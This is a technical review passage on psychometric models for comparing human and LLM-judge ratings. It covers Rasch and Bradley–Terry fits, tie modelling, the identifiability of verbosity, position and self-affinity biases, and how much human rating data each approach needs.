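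In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rated the same summaries.

The human and LLM quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. Their reliabilities were 0.86 and 0.95, so the usual correction for estimation error raises the correlation only to $0.37/\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.95} = 0.41$.

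The choice of human raters had a larger effect. When Cong and colleagues used only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight people and 0.69 with the three experts alone. The low headline correlation therefore reflects differences between experts and crowd workers as well as between people and LLMs. A developer who puts all raters on one scale must still decide which raters' view of quality to use as the standard.

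The study's main question was whether human and LLM raters find the same summaries hard to rate. It measured this with residual hardness, the average distance between a summary's ratings and those the fitted model predicts. For example, if three raters give 5, 3 and 3 and the model predicts 4.2, 3.8 and 3.0, the residual hardness is $(0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.53$. Cong and colleagues stress that residual hardness is not a latent difficulty parameter, since it can also reflect poor model fit.

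Residual hardness for people and for LLMs correlated at 0.28 across summaries, and at 0.15 when each criterion counted separately. A single model fitted to all the ratings gave correlations of 0.35 and 0.17, so the separate fits don't explain the weak relationship. LLMs had more trouble than people with consistency (75% of cases were hard for LLMs and 51% for people) and less trouble with coherence (35% and 57%).

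Random noise probably lowers these correlations, because each human figure for a single criterion averages only eight residuals. A useful benchmark would be how well the residuals of one half of the human panel predict those of the other half.

### Ties and named raters in pairwise data

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) puts human and LLM choices between two answers into one model. Each pair of answers has a latent preference and a separate parameter for how likely a tie is. Each person has a table of error rates, such as how often they report a tie when the model's underlying verdict is a win for answer A. Each LLM judge has a position bias, which the model can estimate because the judge sees every pair in both orders.

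The tie parameter can be estimated only if raters can declare a tie. If they must choose and 60% choose A, the underlying verdicts might be 60% for A and 40% for B, or equally 48% for A, 32% for B and 20% ties, with the ties split 60/40 between A and B.

Zhang and colleagues used their model to recover the planted biases of two people and two judges from 1,000 simulated comparisons. On real summaries, the model found different error patterns for experts and crowd workers without labels for the two groups. But it has no term for length or style, so it treats a judge's preference for long answers as information about which answer is better.

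### Bias terms on MT-Bench without human labels

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* combines both kinds of rating. It uses a Rasch model for single scores and a Bradley–Terry model with bias terms for pairwise choices. Both share one ability parameter for each language model, and the fit gives the two likelihoods equal weight. The data are GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, with no human labels:

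| Bias | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +0.163 | 0.058 to 0.268 |
| Affinity for models from the same company | +0.411 | none given |
| First position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 |

The interval given for position is probably a misprint. The paper describes a clear preference for the second position, which implies that the interval excludes zero. An upper end of −0.076 would exclude zero and would also centre the interval on the estimate.

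The position term is identified because language models appear in both positions, although unevenly. The verbosity term is identified only because the regression, like length-controlled AlpacaEval, estimates one ability per language model. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that the data could not determine the verbosity term if the regression estimated a separate quality for each answer. An extra standard deviation of relative length raises the odds of winning by 18%, but some of that increase may be because the longer answers are better.

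The affinity term has no such source of information. With GPT-4 as the only judge, each model being judged either always comes from the judge's company or never does. Adding 0.4 to the affinity and subtracting 0.4 from every OpenAI model's ability would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The estimate therefore depends on the fit's ridge penalty, which favours small parameters. Suppose two of six models come from the judge's company and appear one unit stronger than the other four. If the penalty treats all parameters alike, the fit will give an affinity of 0.57 even if the two models are better. Ratings of the same answers by people, or by judges from other companies, could identify the affinity if those raters are assumed to have no such preference.

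According to the paper, the models affiliated with the provider receive the largest upward corrections, but removing a judge's favouritism should by itself lower their scores. Either other terms outweigh the affinity or there is an error in the signs.

### Data requirements

The models differ in how many human ratings they need and in what the judge must provide:

| Model | Human ratings | Raters | Output from the judge |
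|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | One per answer | One judge at a time; people can be anonymous | Probabilities, from tokens or about 50 draws |
| Many-facet Rasch | One per answer if the judge rates the same answers | Any number, with a known identity for each severity estimated | One rating per criterion |
| Graded response | Two per answer alongside one judge | At least three to estimate each discrimination | One rating |
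| Choi and colleagues' test | None for the first phase | One judge | Four ratings, one per prompt version |
| *Skewed Score* | One per answer on a shared sample | At least one person and one judge; several of each for partial pooling | One rating |
| BayesJudge | One or more per pair, with ties allowed | Named people | One choice in each order |
| MT-Bench model | None | GPT-4 | Scores and pairwise choices |

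The rater models are easier to use than Bridge when a judge does not provide token probabilities. For 1,000 answers, Bridge would then need 50,000 written judgments, while a Rasch model could use 1,000. Those 1,000 ratings contain less information about each answer, but they can be enough to estimate the judge's severity, which is an average over all of them.

The lack of suitable human data is the greater obstacle. Chatbot Arena has one human vote per pair, so adding an LLM judge gives two ratings per pair. That is enough to compare the raters' severity but not to estimate each rater's discrimination. Cong and colleagues note that very few public summarisation datasets have both repeated human ratings and rater identities. A developer who collects new labels can make it possible to fit these models at little extra cost by recording who gave each rating and having several people rate a random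 subset of the answers.
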